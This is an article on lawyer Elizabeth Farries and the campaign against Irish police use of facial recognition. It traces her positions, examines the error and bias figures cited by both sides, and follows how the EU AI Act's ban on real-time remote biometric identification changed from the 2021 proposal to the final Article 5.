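# Elizabeth Farries on banning biometric surveillance in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

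## Farries, the ICCL and the first calls for a ban, to 2021

Elizabeth Farries is a lawyer and digital policy scholar at University College Dublin (UCD). She argues that police should not use facial recognition technology (FRT), software that compares a face in an image or video with stored faces and scores how alike they are. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. While the EU was still negotiating it, Farries and a group of Irish experts cited it in opposing the Irish government, which wanted to give FRT to the Garda Síochána, Ireland's national police and security service.

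Her position grew firmer. In 2019 she objected to particular cameras as invasive and probably unlawful. In June 2022, in *Experts’ red line on policing facial recognition technologies*, Farries, Bracken-Roche and colleagues asked the Irish justice minister for a full moratorium, which would halt use but not ban it permanently. She later helped draft *Eyes on the Watchers*, a set of principles in which Cronin, Saavedra Rionda and colleagues go further, arguing that legislation cannot currently contain the risks and so police "should be banned from using FRT".

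Farries qualified as a barrister and solicitor in British Columbia and has a background in litigation, intellectual property and human rights law. She ran the information rights programme of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation. According to the ICCL's undated profile, *Elizabeth Farries, Information Rights Director*, she also led the surveillance work of the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO), which links the ICCL with 14 other national groups. ICCL posts from 2018 and 2019 tagged with her name deal mostly with the Public Services Card, a state identity card. In another, the ICCL asks the Garda why officers planned to record the names, addresses and photo identification of residents of one Dublin street before a papal visit.

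She left the ICCL post in the second half of 2020, or by January 2021 at the latest. The Digital Repository of Ireland's *COVID-19 and Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) lists her as the ICCL's director of information rights at an event on 25 June 2020. The ICCL's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) records her departure after three years, and by January 2021 INCLO used only her UCD title. Her ICCL and UCD jobs had overlapped for a time, since the ICCL's profile of her as director already calls her an assistant professor. She still worked with INCLO after leaving the ICCL. In *Submissions of the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO)*, Farries and Cronin (2022) wrote to the UN's human rights office on the network's behalf, and Farries signed as an INCLO fellow and co-director of the UCD Centre for Digital Policy. She now directs the centre and is a senior fellow of INCLO, according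 to the centre's *Elizabeth Farries*. Her co-author Olga Cronin, a former journalist, had joined the ICCL and INCLO's shared information rights programme in April 2020.

### How facial recognition works

Cronin and colleagues describe four steps:

1. **Detection.** The software finds a face in an image or video and returns the coordinates of a box around it.
2. **Alignment.** It scales or crops the face to a standard form, so that it can be compared with others.
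3. **Representation.** It converts the pixels into data suited to comparison, often a template, which is a numerical description of the face.
4. **Matching.** It compares that data with stored faces and produces a probability score.

The result is an estimate of likeness, which a person then has to interpret. Its quality depends on the picture police start from, known as the probe image. A turned head, poor light or sunglasses make the comparison harder. The quality depends just as much on the watchlist, the set of known faces that the system compares with the faces it captures. If a list of fugitives is out of date, an accurate match can still lead to a wrongful arrest.

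The four steps serve two different purposes. In verification, the software compares a face with one stored image to confirm that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. In identification, it compares an unknown face with many stored ones to find out who somebody is. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide from the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), points out that misidentification becomes more likely as the database grows. If a system wrongly matched one comparison in 100,000 (an invented figure), a stranger would almost never unlock your phone, but a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches.

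Remote biometric identification is the AI Act's term for identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their bodily features with a database. Whether a system is remote does not depend on a set distance. In EDRi's example of an airport, a traveller who has enrolled in advance and steps up to a kiosk is not being remotely identified, because the kiosk scans nobody else. Ceiling cameras that look for passengers who have not enrolled are remote, because they have to scan everyone in the hall. Campaigners therefore call such systems mass surveillance, by which they mean scanning everyone in a place without suspicion of any particular person.

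Police can identify people live or without significant delay, which the Act calls real-time identification, or from footage recorded earlier, which is retrospective identification ("post" in the Act's wording). EDRi sees no meaningful human rights difference between the two, and thinks retrospective identification is sometimes worse because it lets police reconstruct where a person went and whom they met over weeks or years. This argument is persuasive when police run a whole archive of street footage through the software. It is less persuasive when they search from a single still of one suspect, because nobody else in the street needs to be scanned. Even then, the software searches everyone in the database, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

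### The Irish cameras of 2019 and 2020

The ICCL's early objections mostly concerned uses of facial recognition outside policing. In December 2019 reports emerged that Dublin's new children's hospital might install facial recognition cameras made by Hikvision, a Chinese company whose equipment had been linked to the detention of Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang. In the ICCL's *Concern at growing use of unnecessary and possibly illegal Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Farries called the idea "incredibly invasive". She said that children have enhanced data protection rights and that the technology was "expensive, inaccurate, discriminatory, and in this situation, likely unlawful". She asked whether the hospital had carried out a data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The ICCL also complained that organisations were adopting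 the technology without a clear legal basis or adequate tests of necessity. The demanding form of that test, strict necessity, allows a measure that limits rights only if no less intrusive measure would work.

Ireland's data protection watchdog told the hospital that it would most likely have to conduct an assessment first, according to the Irish Examiner's *Watchdog warning over mooted facial recognition cameras at Children's Hospital*. This stopped short of the prediction that the technology was "likely unlawful". The Irish Times' *Facial recognition technology latest woe at national children's hospital* cited some precedent in Farries's favour, as Sweden's regulator had fined a school over the technology that year. The health minister, however, told parliament that fewer than 3% of the hospital's cameras had the potential for high-definition facial recognition.

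A case in west Dublin gave firmer support to her narrower point about assessments. Finnan (2020), in *Council Installed Cameras with Facial Recognition on Football Pitch*, found that Dublin City Council had put up four Hikvision cameras at a pitch there in November 2018, with a recorder capable of facial recognition, and had done no impact assessment. Farries, for the ICCL, said the council should not be using the technology without one. It was unclear whether the system had ever identified anybody. A council spokesperson said nobody had been aware of the issues at the time, and promised ordinary cameras instead. Eoin O'Dell, a law lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, called the case mission creep. This is more usually called function creep, when a tool approved for one purpose comes to be used for others.

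Early in 2020, a school in Kilkenny dropped a plan to use facial recognition technology (FRT) against truancy after the ICCL alerted the press. Yet at the end of that year the ICCL still described itself only as "opposed to the unquestioned roll-out of FRT", a weaker position than calling for a ban.

### INCLO's thirteen countries

INCLO's *In Focus* (January 2021), a collection of cases from 13 countries, shows the same caution. Its most solid case is from Wales, where South Wales Police scanned roughly 500,000 faces on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Ed Bridges, one of the people scanned, went to court with the help of Liberty, INCLO's British member. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the use of the technology unlawful because the legal framework was inadequate to justify the intrusion on privacy, the police's impact assessment did not comply with the law, and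 the force had not independently investigated whether the software discriminated by race or sex. These findings do not permanently rule out the technology, and a government could use them to write a better law.

In two of the other cases, police detained people by mistake. In Detroit, software matched a grainy still of a shoplifter with Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. Police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours, though the mistake became obvious when they questioned him the next day. In Buenos Aires, police detained a woman after a camera flagged her over a 2006 warrant that had long since expired. Better face matching would not have helped her, because the error was in the watchlist.

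Not every case is such strong evidence. Those from Ireland, India and Australia concern plans. The company behind the Johannesburg cameras denied that they enabled facial recognition, and in Hungary the secret service ran about 6,000 searches in 2018, which led to four arrests. Some of the accuracy figures also need care. INCLO gives the London police system "an error rate of 81 per cent", but according to the headline it cites, 81% of the people whom the system flagged were innocent. This is a serious failing, since officers may stop those people, but it does not mean that the software misidentified four in five of the faces it scanned. INCLO's evidence of bias includes a study in which programs misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women in more than 20% of cases and of light-skinned men in under 1%, but guessing gender is a different task from identification. Tests by the US National Institute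 of Standards and Technology, which INCLO also cites, are more relevant to policing. In those tests, false matches were most frequent for West African, East African and East Asian faces, and more frequent for women than for men.

INCLO asked for "robust laws" and a public, democratic debate. Some of its members went further. Liberty called for a ban, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association called for a moratorium until there had been public debate and better regulation. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union wanted a precise legal framework. The Canadian group's Brenda McPhail wrote in the collection that software able to recognise everyone reliably would be more dangerous, because nobody could remain anonymous in a crowd. If McPhail is right, fixing the bias does not remove the danger, and campaigners who base their case on error rates are relying on a flaw that engineers may fix.

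Farries had a small part in the collection. Cronin wrote the Irish case, on the children's hospital, which quotes Farries as a UCD academic. The quotation repeats her ICCL statement of December 2019 almost word for word, and Cronin reused some of her 2019 phrasing in the body of the case. Cronin also moderated INCLO's launch of the collection. Farries may have helped plan the work, which the ICCL and its partners prepared during 2020, but INCLO does not credit her with any of it.

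### The Commission's proposal and the calls for a wider ban

By then EDRi was coordinating a campaign in Brussels for an outright ban, under the name Reclaim Your Face. On 7 January 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, registered a citizens' initiative against biometric mass surveillance, as EDRi announced. Such an initiative is a formal petition, and the Commission must respond if it gathers a million signatures. Five days later EDRi and 61 other organisations wrote to the Commission asking for limits on AI in the law then in preparation (EDRi, *Civil society calls for AI red lines*, 2021). The uses they wanted prohibited or legally restricted included facial recognition in public spaces and AI in border control, according to the monitoring group Statewatch (2021). In March, 116 members of the European Parliament supported the call, as eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI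 Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reported.

On 1 April a coalition of 56 organisations wrote again, this time to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, according to EDRi (2021). They wanted a specific ban on what ARTICLE 19's *European Commission must ban biometric mass surveillance* describes as "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted use of biometrics" in public. EU data protection law already prohibited most processing of biometric data in principle, but the signatories said that companies and public authorities were getting round the prohibition, for instance by claiming that people had consented, and that regulators were not enforcing it. The letters came from organisations, and Farries had left the ICCL by the time of the first one, so any ICCL signature would not have been hers.

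The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
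- to find, identify or prosecute a suspect in any of the 32 kinds of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in urgent cases police could start and request approval afterwards. Each member state would decide whether to allow the exceptions.

Under the proposal, police could still identify people from recorded footage, a practice EDRi calls far more common than live identification. The Commission classed this retrospective identification as high-risk, which meant checks and paperwork for suppliers and users. The ban applied only to law enforcement, so shops, universities and local councils stayed under existing data protection law. It would not have covered the children's hospital or the football pitch, the subjects of Farries's first objections.

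EDRi also feared that the exceptions would serve as a "blueprint" for mass surveillance. The proposal alone gave police no powers, because a national parliament would first have to pass a law. But EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) notes that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. A list of approved purposes could make it easier for a government to become the first to allow it.

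The EU's own data protection authorities largely sided with the campaigners. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions, called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voice and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, by any user and in any context. Xabier Lareo of the EDPS explained the reasoning that November at a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*. Lareo argued that the exceptions "still imply mass surveillance" and that once the equipment is in place, its use will tend to spread. The first claim is sound, because police using live cameras to find one missing child have to scan everyone who walks past. Lareo also argued that Europe's relatively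 low crime rate shows the technology to be unnecessary. This is weaker, since a low average crime rate is little evidence of whether police could have found a particular child by other means.

Parliament's resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in criminal justice was more mixed. It called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces, and for a permanent ban on recognising people there by features such as gait or voice. It asked only for a moratorium on police facial recognition used to identify people, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium was to last until the technology met fundamental rights standards and gave unbiased results, the law provided strict safeguards, and there was evidence that police needed the technology. The resolution did not bind the Commission or the member states.

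## The case against police facial recognition in Ireland, 2022 to 2023

The Irish government's plan to let gardaí use facial recognition became public on 25 May 2022, when McEntee (2022) announced it to them in *Speech by Minister for Justice Helen McEntee to the Garda Representative Association*. The government was already preparing a bill to give officers body cameras, and she intended to amend it to include the new power.

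McEntee said that officers had searched thousands of hours of CCTV by hand in some murder cases, and that software might do in minutes what would take people tens of thousands of hours. She said that Europol and Interpol already used the technology, and that foreign police forces used it to look for missing children and to tackle child sexual exploitation and terrorism. A match could also clear suspects by placing them elsewhere at the time of the crime. She promised that people would make the decisions and that she would prohibit racial profiling and indiscriminate surveillance. She rejected a ban, arguing that public safety must sometimes override "the absolute right to privacy". Privacy is not an absolute right in European law, which lets states limit it where necessary, so the question was whether the Garda needed this tool.

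Farries responded on the radio the same day. She said there was evidence that the technology "actually makes society less safe", because it was inaccurate and discriminatory and could lead to wrongful arrests (Quann, *Garda facial recognition 'moves us towards dystopian society'*, 2022). She did not compare crime in places with and without it, so her examples do not establish that it makes society less safe. Pat Marry, a former detective inspector, expected police to treat it like phone records, with officers needing a good reason to search and defence lawyers challenging the results in court. The ICCL, which Farries had by then left, called for an outright ban on police use (Law Society of Ireland, *Doubts expressed on garda use of facial recognition tech*, 2022).

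### From a moratorium to outright opposition

Farries and her co-authors at first asked for a full moratorium, which was less than the ICCL asked for, and did not say what would end it. She wrote the open letter of 2 June with Ciara Bracken-Roche of Maynooth University and Olga Cronin, and experts from seven universities and 13 NGOs signed it, according to Maynooth University's *Ireland experts’ red-line on garda facial recognition tech* (2022). The letter, on the website of the UCD Centre for Digital Policy, briefly makes most of the case against the technology. It objects that the technology scans people without suspicion, makes biased errors, and would go to a police force that had not resolved problems with the cameras and drones it already had. The signatories also objected to the use of a committee-stage amendment, which would have come late in the bill's passage and avoided the usual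 consultation and debate.

On 20 June six of the signatories sent ministers a longer version, the UCD Centre for Digital Policy's *Policing facial recognition technology* (2022). They added error figures and argued that software which seems unbiased in a laboratory can still discriminate on the street. They also noted that the Irish parliament's justice committee had recommended in December 2021 that gardaí not use facial recognition. They overstated the European Parliament's position when they wrote that it had "rejected the use of this technology". They correctly said that its 2021 resolution called for a ban on police biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces, but the resolution asked only for a moratorium on most other police facial recognition.

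Justice officials and gardaí briefed the group on 10 November. Farries, Liam Herrick of the ICCL and five other academics replied on 23 November, in the UCD Centre for Digital Policy's *Ireland’s ongoing plans to legislate for policing facial recognition technologies* (2022). By their account, gardaí had said repeatedly that accuracy was not a concern, and the department had not yet formally consulted Ireland's data protection regulator. They asked how anyone could audit software whose makers keep its workings secret. They no longer asked for a moratorium, as the June letter had, but urged McEntee to "abandon" the technology. They also counted the June signatories among those who had "called for bans".

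In April 2023 Bracken-Roche, Farries and Cronin made their case in The Irish Times with *Facial-recognition technology will turn gardaí into roaming surveillance units*, which concentrated on body cameras. The ICCL's *Policing Facial Recognition Technologies* (2023), a briefing the group prepared for members of parliament that May, was the most demanding of the five documents. It called on the state to produce Irish evidence that the technology was strictly necessary, show that less intrusive measures would not do, and set minimum accuracy levels in advance. It also called for tests on different demographic groups and trials with consenting volunteers before any police use. Yet after listing these requirements, the briefing concluded that "we do not support the uptake of policing FRTs".

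The two positions are compatible if the authors thought the state could not meet the requirements, but they left it unclear whether they would change their minds if it did. Farries's interviews were ambiguous in the same way. In *Facial recognition technology 'cannot be safely rolled out' in Ireland*, she told Cox that the risks "can't be safeguarded by legislation", but also that decisions about legislation could follow if the public agreed to the technology after consultation. In a later interview with Cox, *FRT on garda body cameras could open door to 'mass surveillance'*, she said that some experts wanted much more work done first and others wanted to drop the technology altogether.

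The complaint about procedure had the clearest result. On 20 June 2023 McEntee moved facial recognition into a separate bill, with a High Court judge to report on its use each year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *High Court judge to report on garda use of FRT* (2023). She had faced pressure from the experts and from the Green Party, a member of the governing coalition, which had repeatedly opposed the amendment.

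### Surveillance and function creep

The group's main objection was that facial recognition processes everybody's face to find one person. Police surveillance normally begins with a reasonable suspicion about somebody. In the April 2023 article, Bracken-Roche, Farries and Cronin imagined body cameras scanning and cataloguing anyone who walked past a garda or a garda dog or horse. McEntee's speech had instead described searching recorded footage. In Echo Live's *McEntee says gardaí will not ‘live profile anybody’ with facial recognition*, she promised that no guards would be "walking down Grafton Street live profiling anybody". But the experts had some reason for concern, since they understood from the November briefing that the plans covered both live and retrospective use.

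The UCD Centre for Digital Policy (2023) went further, writing that gardaí would store recordings of their encounters with the public indefinitely and be able to tag each person's faceprint to each encounter. McEntee had made no such proposal in her speech.

The group argued that searching recordings is still intrusive. It cited the European Data Protection Board, which holds that processing biometric data seriously interferes with rights even if police delete a person's template as soon as the search finds no match. The May 2023 briefing also quotes the European Parliament's research service, which considers the risk of persistent tracking from recordings "at least equivalent" to that from live use, because there are more images to search.

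The evidence that people would change their behaviour, the so-called chilling effect, is weaker. In the letter to Cabinet, the group supported this claim with a 2016 study of Facebook users who knew about American internet monitoring, a different kind of surveillance from cameras in a Dublin street. Farries's example of Moscow, where police used the technology on anti-government protesters, shows why people might stay away from a protest, but not how many would in Ireland.

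The argument about function creep has better support. According to the April article, Austrian police reportedly used a system intended for serious crime to identify protesters. A columnist in The Irish Times offered an Irish precedent, writing that the government had justified access to communications data by citing terrorism and child abuse, and that the state then made 62,000 requests in five years. The facial recognition plan also grew before it became law. McEntee (2023), in *Opening statement*, told parliament's justice committee that she was extending the bill "as a direct result of the recent disorder", meaning the Dublin riot of 23 November 2023, and the draft covered riot and violent disorder. Unlike a quiet change in police practice, this expansion was public and open to debate in parliament.

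The group thought the Garda's record made the risk worse. The data protection regulator had found officers running a CCTV scheme who were "unaware of the full range of technical features" of their system. In October 2022 the ICCL alleged that gardaí were unlawfully keeping files on people they had already cleared of producing or sharing child abuse images. These are management failures that training and supervision could in principle correct, but they are a reason to doubt that gardaí would follow a code of practice merely because one existed.

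### What the error figures measure

On the radio in May 2022 Farries said that London's police system had "an error rate of 81%", and the group repeated the figure to Cabinet. It comes from Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial*, who observed six trials of live cameras. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse:

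- officers rejected 16 as not credible;
- four people disappeared into the crowd before officers could stop them;
- officers stopped the other 22 and checked their identity, and found 14 matches wrong and eight right.

The eight confirmed matches are 19% of the 42, and the remaining 81% became the "error rate". But officers never checked the identities of 20 of the 42 people, and Fussey and Murray warn in a footnote against assuming that all those matches were wrong. The true share of wrong matches is between 33%, if all 20 unchecked matches were right, and 81%, if none were. Among the people officers checked, 64% of the matches were wrong. The Metropolitan Police preferred to count errors as a share of all the faces scanned, which gave 0.1%, according to Thompson (2019) in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

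Birhane and Farries (2024), in *Briefing for the General Scheme of the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices)*, told the justice committee that police in South Wales had scanned 508,542 faces and wrongly identified over 3,000 people, an inaccuracy of over 88%. The 88% is the share of matches that were wrong, which implies roughly 3,400 matches in all. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supplied the figures, calculates its percentages this way. The wrong matches were about 0.6% of all faces scanned.

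One early event also accounts for most of the South Wales total. At a football final in Cardiff in 2017, the system produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 were wrong, according to Statewatch (2018). Roughly three in four of the remaining matches were also wrong.

Both ways of counting are honest, but they measure different things. A passer-by had only a small chance of being falsely matched, but most of the alerts that officers saw were wrong. This is due as much to arithmetic as to bad software, because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, and so even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

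The Irish Times column applied test results from a better system to Dublin Airport. The UK's National Physical Laboratory had tested the software used by the London and South Wales forces, as described in Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The columnist gave the results as 89% accuracy and one false match in 6,000 at the default setting. With 28.1 million passengers in 2022, that would mean about 4,680 false matches a year, or nearly 400 a month. If one passenger in 100,000 were on the watchlist (an invented figure), the system would correctly flag about 250 of those 281 people, and about 95% of its alerts would still be wrong. Nobody had proposed live police cameras at the airport, and these rates do not apply to the searches of recorded footage that the government was planning.

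### Newer tests of accuracy and bias

The group based its claims of bias partly on Gender Shades, a 2018 study of software that classifies faces by gender, which INCLO had also cited. In May 2023 the group insisted that the evidence was "not outdated", but the programs in that study are now mainly of historical interest. Birhane and Farries also cited research in which image software labelled dark-skinned people as criminals or apes. Police face matching, by contrast, compares faces and does not assign people to such categories.

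The Garda's evidence had problems too. In February 2024 its chief information officer, Andrew O'Sullivan, claimed 99% accuracy, citing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Joint Committee on Justice's *Report on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny* (2024), the figures came from February 2023 and concerned one Chinese algorithm, whose worst false match rate was 0.71%, for West African women aged 65 to 99. Birhane, writing alone in *We're headed for big problems if gardaí get facial recognition technology* (The Irish Times, 2024), objected that O'Sullivan had picked the best of hundreds of algorithms, and that NIST had used clear photographs while gardaí would use CCTV.

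A further problem is that the test measured verification, not identification. At a false match rate of 0.71%, a search through 1,000 faces would produce about seven false matches. Police can reduce that number by raising the threshold for a match, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

The strongest evidence for the group's warning about bias came later, from Britain. In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL tests of the software that British police use to search the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. These searches are retrospective, which makes them closer to the Irish plan than the London and Cardiff cameras. The tests measured how often the software returns a wrong candidate when the person is not in the database. The journalist Tom Quinn reports rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for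 white people. A search for a Black person was therefore more than 130 times as likely to return a wrong candidate as a search for a white person.

Those rates applied at a lower match threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after objecting that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not known about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

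The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that the NPL also tested Idemia's algorithm, which is intended for a new national service. If the new software performs as the Home Office says, engineers can remove much of the bias that the group described. But police could still choose a setting that gives them more suspects and more errors.

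### Why better accuracy would not settle the matter

In the open letter, the signatories had already argued that "even if accuracy were to improve", police could still deploy the technology indiscriminately and add to over-policing in areas with marginalised groups. If police point even a perfectly accurate camera mainly at one community, they will mainly catch offenders from that community. Farries similarly argued on the radio that improved accuracy "doesn't save" the technology from discrimination.

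People can also wrongly trust a result. The November letter cites the case of a former mascot of the Dublin football club Shamrock Rovers, whom Bulgarian authorities detained after a faulty match. The group says human review failed because police chose to follow the software. The case weakens McEntee's assurance that a person would always decide, though a single case cannot show how often such failures happen.

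Farries's other reason would apply even if the software made no errors. She asked whether society should make it impossible for anyone to remain "just a face in the crowd". The group took up the same phrase in its letter to Cabinet, citing Brenda McPhail's contribution to INCLO's 2021 collection. This objection grows stronger as the software improves. It also suggests why a moratorium was an awkward demand for the group. A pause makes sense when engineers and legislators can repair the faults, but it achieves little if the danger is that the technology works.

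### The Garda's case after the Dublin riot

The riot was the government's most vivid example. McEntee told the justice committee in December 2023 that making gardaí trawl manually through thousands of hours of footage was "a shocking waste of their time". In February 2024 the Garda Commissioner, Drew Harris, told the same committee that footage of the riot ran to more than 22,000 hours and that a single murder investigation could involve more than 50,000, according to RTÉ's *Manual image processing by gardaí 'unfeasible'*. Eight people had been sorting the riot footage since the day after the riot. If each watched eight hours a day at normal speed, they would need about 344 days, with no days off, to watch it all.

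Harris's most serious example was a child abuse investigation in which one phone had gathered some 650,000 images in about two months. Gardaí counted 54 victims and identified 51, which Harris said would have been impossible without specialist software. Without such tools, he warned, "the months are rolling on and abuse is carrying on". Submissions to the committee also said that several gardaí were on long-term sick leave because of the trauma of viewing this material. Some argued that human rights themselves oblige the state to investigate serious crimes, and that software looking for one person may intrude less than officers watching everybody.

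Harris also said that critics had created "a huge distortion", because gardaí wanted to search recordings and had "no database of pictures" to compare them with (Western People, *‘Huge distortion’ over advent of facial recognition technology, Drew Harris says*). But when police search street footage for one suspect, they search the faces of everyone in it. The committee also noted that the draft bill did allow comparison with databases, and asked for it to be redrafted.

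In May 2023, six months before the riot, the group's members wrote on the UCD page that saving hours is "an argument of convenience, not one of strict necessity". This objection is strongest in the case of the riot, because the violence was over, more staff could have shortened the search, and the footage would include bystanders who had done nothing wrong. Witnesses also told the committee that the technology could not identify rioters who had covered their faces, and that the European Data Protection Board's guidelines treated its use in riots as unlawful.

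The same answer is much weaker for child abuse, where delay can mean that the abuse continues. Assigning more officers would be slower and would expose more of them to the images. But gardaí already used image analysis and recognition tools in these investigations, so Harris's example is better evidence that such software is useful than that a new power was needed. Harris replied that the law had a gap. By the Garda's own account, only one of the eight uses it wanted involved identifying people by their faces, and the other seven involved filtering large amounts of evidence. To meet the test of strict necessity, the government would have had to show for each use why less intrusive software would not do. In February 2024 the committee's first recommendation was still that the government publish its reasons for introducing the technology.

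## How the EU ban changed, and what the Irish experts said it would forbid, 2022 to 2024

Farries and her colleagues also argued that the coming AI Act would forbid at least part of what the Irish government was planning. The argument's strength depended on which version of the Act they meant, because the EU's institutions took more than two years to agree on the ban.

### The drafts of 2022

In the 20 June 2022 letter to ministers, posted on the UCD Centre for Digital Policy website, Farries and five others wrote that it would be "premature" to legislate while the EU was still drafting the Act. They said the uses suggested for Ireland "conflict with the draft", citing an Irish Times report that gardaí would be able to use real-time facial recognition.

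The first claim was sensible, since a country that legislated in 2022 might soon have to rewrite its law. The second was too strong, because the draft they referred to, the Commission's 2021 proposal, let national parliaments permit live identification for three purposes and did not ban retrospective identification. McEntee's examples of missing children and terrorism fitted those purposes fairly well. An Irish law would have conflicted with the proposal only if it went beyond these exceptions or left out the required approval.

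The group raised the point again in a November letter to McEntee, which the UCD Centre for Digital Policy also published. They noted her department's assurance that Ireland would amend any facial recognition law to comply with the Act, and asked why the state was spending money on a law that "may need to be significantly amended in the near future". They also wrote that Ireland "will be subject to" the Act, which is less certain than their wording suggests.

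The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. It kept the Commission's basic approach of a ban on live police use with exceptions. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* lists the exceptions in the earlier drafts as finding a missing person, stopping terrorism or locating a suspect in a major crime.

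### Parliament's complete ban

The European Parliament went much further. In *European Parliament strengthens protection of citizens’ fundamental rights in AI Act vote*, McCourt (2023) explained for the ICCL that two parliamentary committees had agreed a text on 11 May 2023 that would ban all live facial recognition in public spaces, with no exceptions. The ban would have applied to councils and hospitals as well as police. The text would also have banned analysing recorded footage from public spaces, except by police prosecuting serious crimes, with a judge's approval in each case.

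The experts' briefing for Irish politicians is dated one day before that vote. In it, Farries and six others wrote that Article 5 of "the current version" prohibited real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces "with no exceptions", and prohibited the analysis of recordings without prior judicial authorisation. This was accurate about the draft before Parliament's committees, and the ICCL copy of the briefing links to a Euractiv report of a deal among MEPs. But the draft was not settled law, and the group did not mention that the Council's position, then five months old, still contained exceptions. An Irish politician could easily have concluded that the EU had already settled the matter. The group did, however, call the Act "forthcoming" and wrote only that real-time use by gardaí "may come into direct conflict" with it.

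On the web page that accompanied the briefing, the UCD Centre for Digital Policy wrote that the EU was set to ban police facial recognition "in all but the most serious of circumstances". The briefing, however, had described a ban on live use without exceptions. The two accounts are compatible if the page was summarising the rules for live and retrospective use together, since Parliament's text let police search recordings in serious cases. But readers could not have known this, because the page did not separate the two uses.

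The page also stated that the original Irish proposal "would be illegal under the current EU AI Act". In May 2023 the Act existed only as competing drafts. As a prediction about live identification, however, the page's looser wording was closer to the final law than the briefing was.

The ICCL welcomed the committee vote without Farries. Olga Cronin said the vote had "very serious implications" for the government's plans, but objected that police could still search recordings in some circumstances. Kris Shrishak, the ICCL senior fellow who spoke for it on the Act, said Parliament had "fixed many loopholes", but complained that it had stopped regulators from examining the source code of AI systems. The Irish experts had earlier raised a directly related question about auditing the software.

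The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It kept the complete ban on live use and the narrow exception for recordings. In a second ICCL statement published that day, *ICCL welcomes AI Act vote in European Parliament* (Connolly, 2023), Shrishak said the vote sent "a clear message to the other EU institutions". Liam Herrick, the ICCL's executive director, called the vote "a serious blow" to the plan for gardaí and asked McEntee to at least publish her proposals.

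The vote was more a political setback than a legal one. It only settled what Parliament would ask for in negotiations, and Biometric Update's *US state, Ireland curb police use of facial recognition* warned that much could change once negotiators combined Parliament's text with the Commission's and the Council's. Even if they had accepted Parliament's text in full, gardaí could still have searched recordings when investigating serious crimes, with a judge's approval, and searching recordings was the use McEntee had emphasised. She moved to a separate bill six days after the vote, but she was also under pressure at home.

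### The compromise of December 2023

By November, Biometric Update reported, Parliament was seriously considering allowing some live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks. The deal departed from the full ban Parliament had voted for, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The full ban had been Parliament's position for about seven months, from the committee vote to the deal. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025.

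The final ban is closer to the Commission's proposal than to Parliament's, and again applies only to law enforcement. But Parliament gained narrower exceptions than the Commission had proposed, and more requirements for police to meet before using them.

### Live identification under Article 5

Under the final text of Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

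- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence on the list in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

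The Commission had proposed 32 kinds of offence and a threshold of three years. *Annex II*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists 16, among them terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The list omits riot, which the Irish draft law of December 2023 covered. Police could search live for a rioter only if they suspected that person of a listed offence, such as grievous bodily injury, or if another of the three purposes applied.

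A suitable purpose is not enough. Before police use the cameras, the following must be in place:

1. The country's parliament must have passed a law allowing live identification. It can allow all three purposes, some of them or none, and it must specify the offences.
2. The police must have assessed the effect on fundamental rights.
3. They must have registered the system in an EU database.
4. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, must have authorised that particular use. The judge or authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the time, the place and the people sought to what is strictly necessary.

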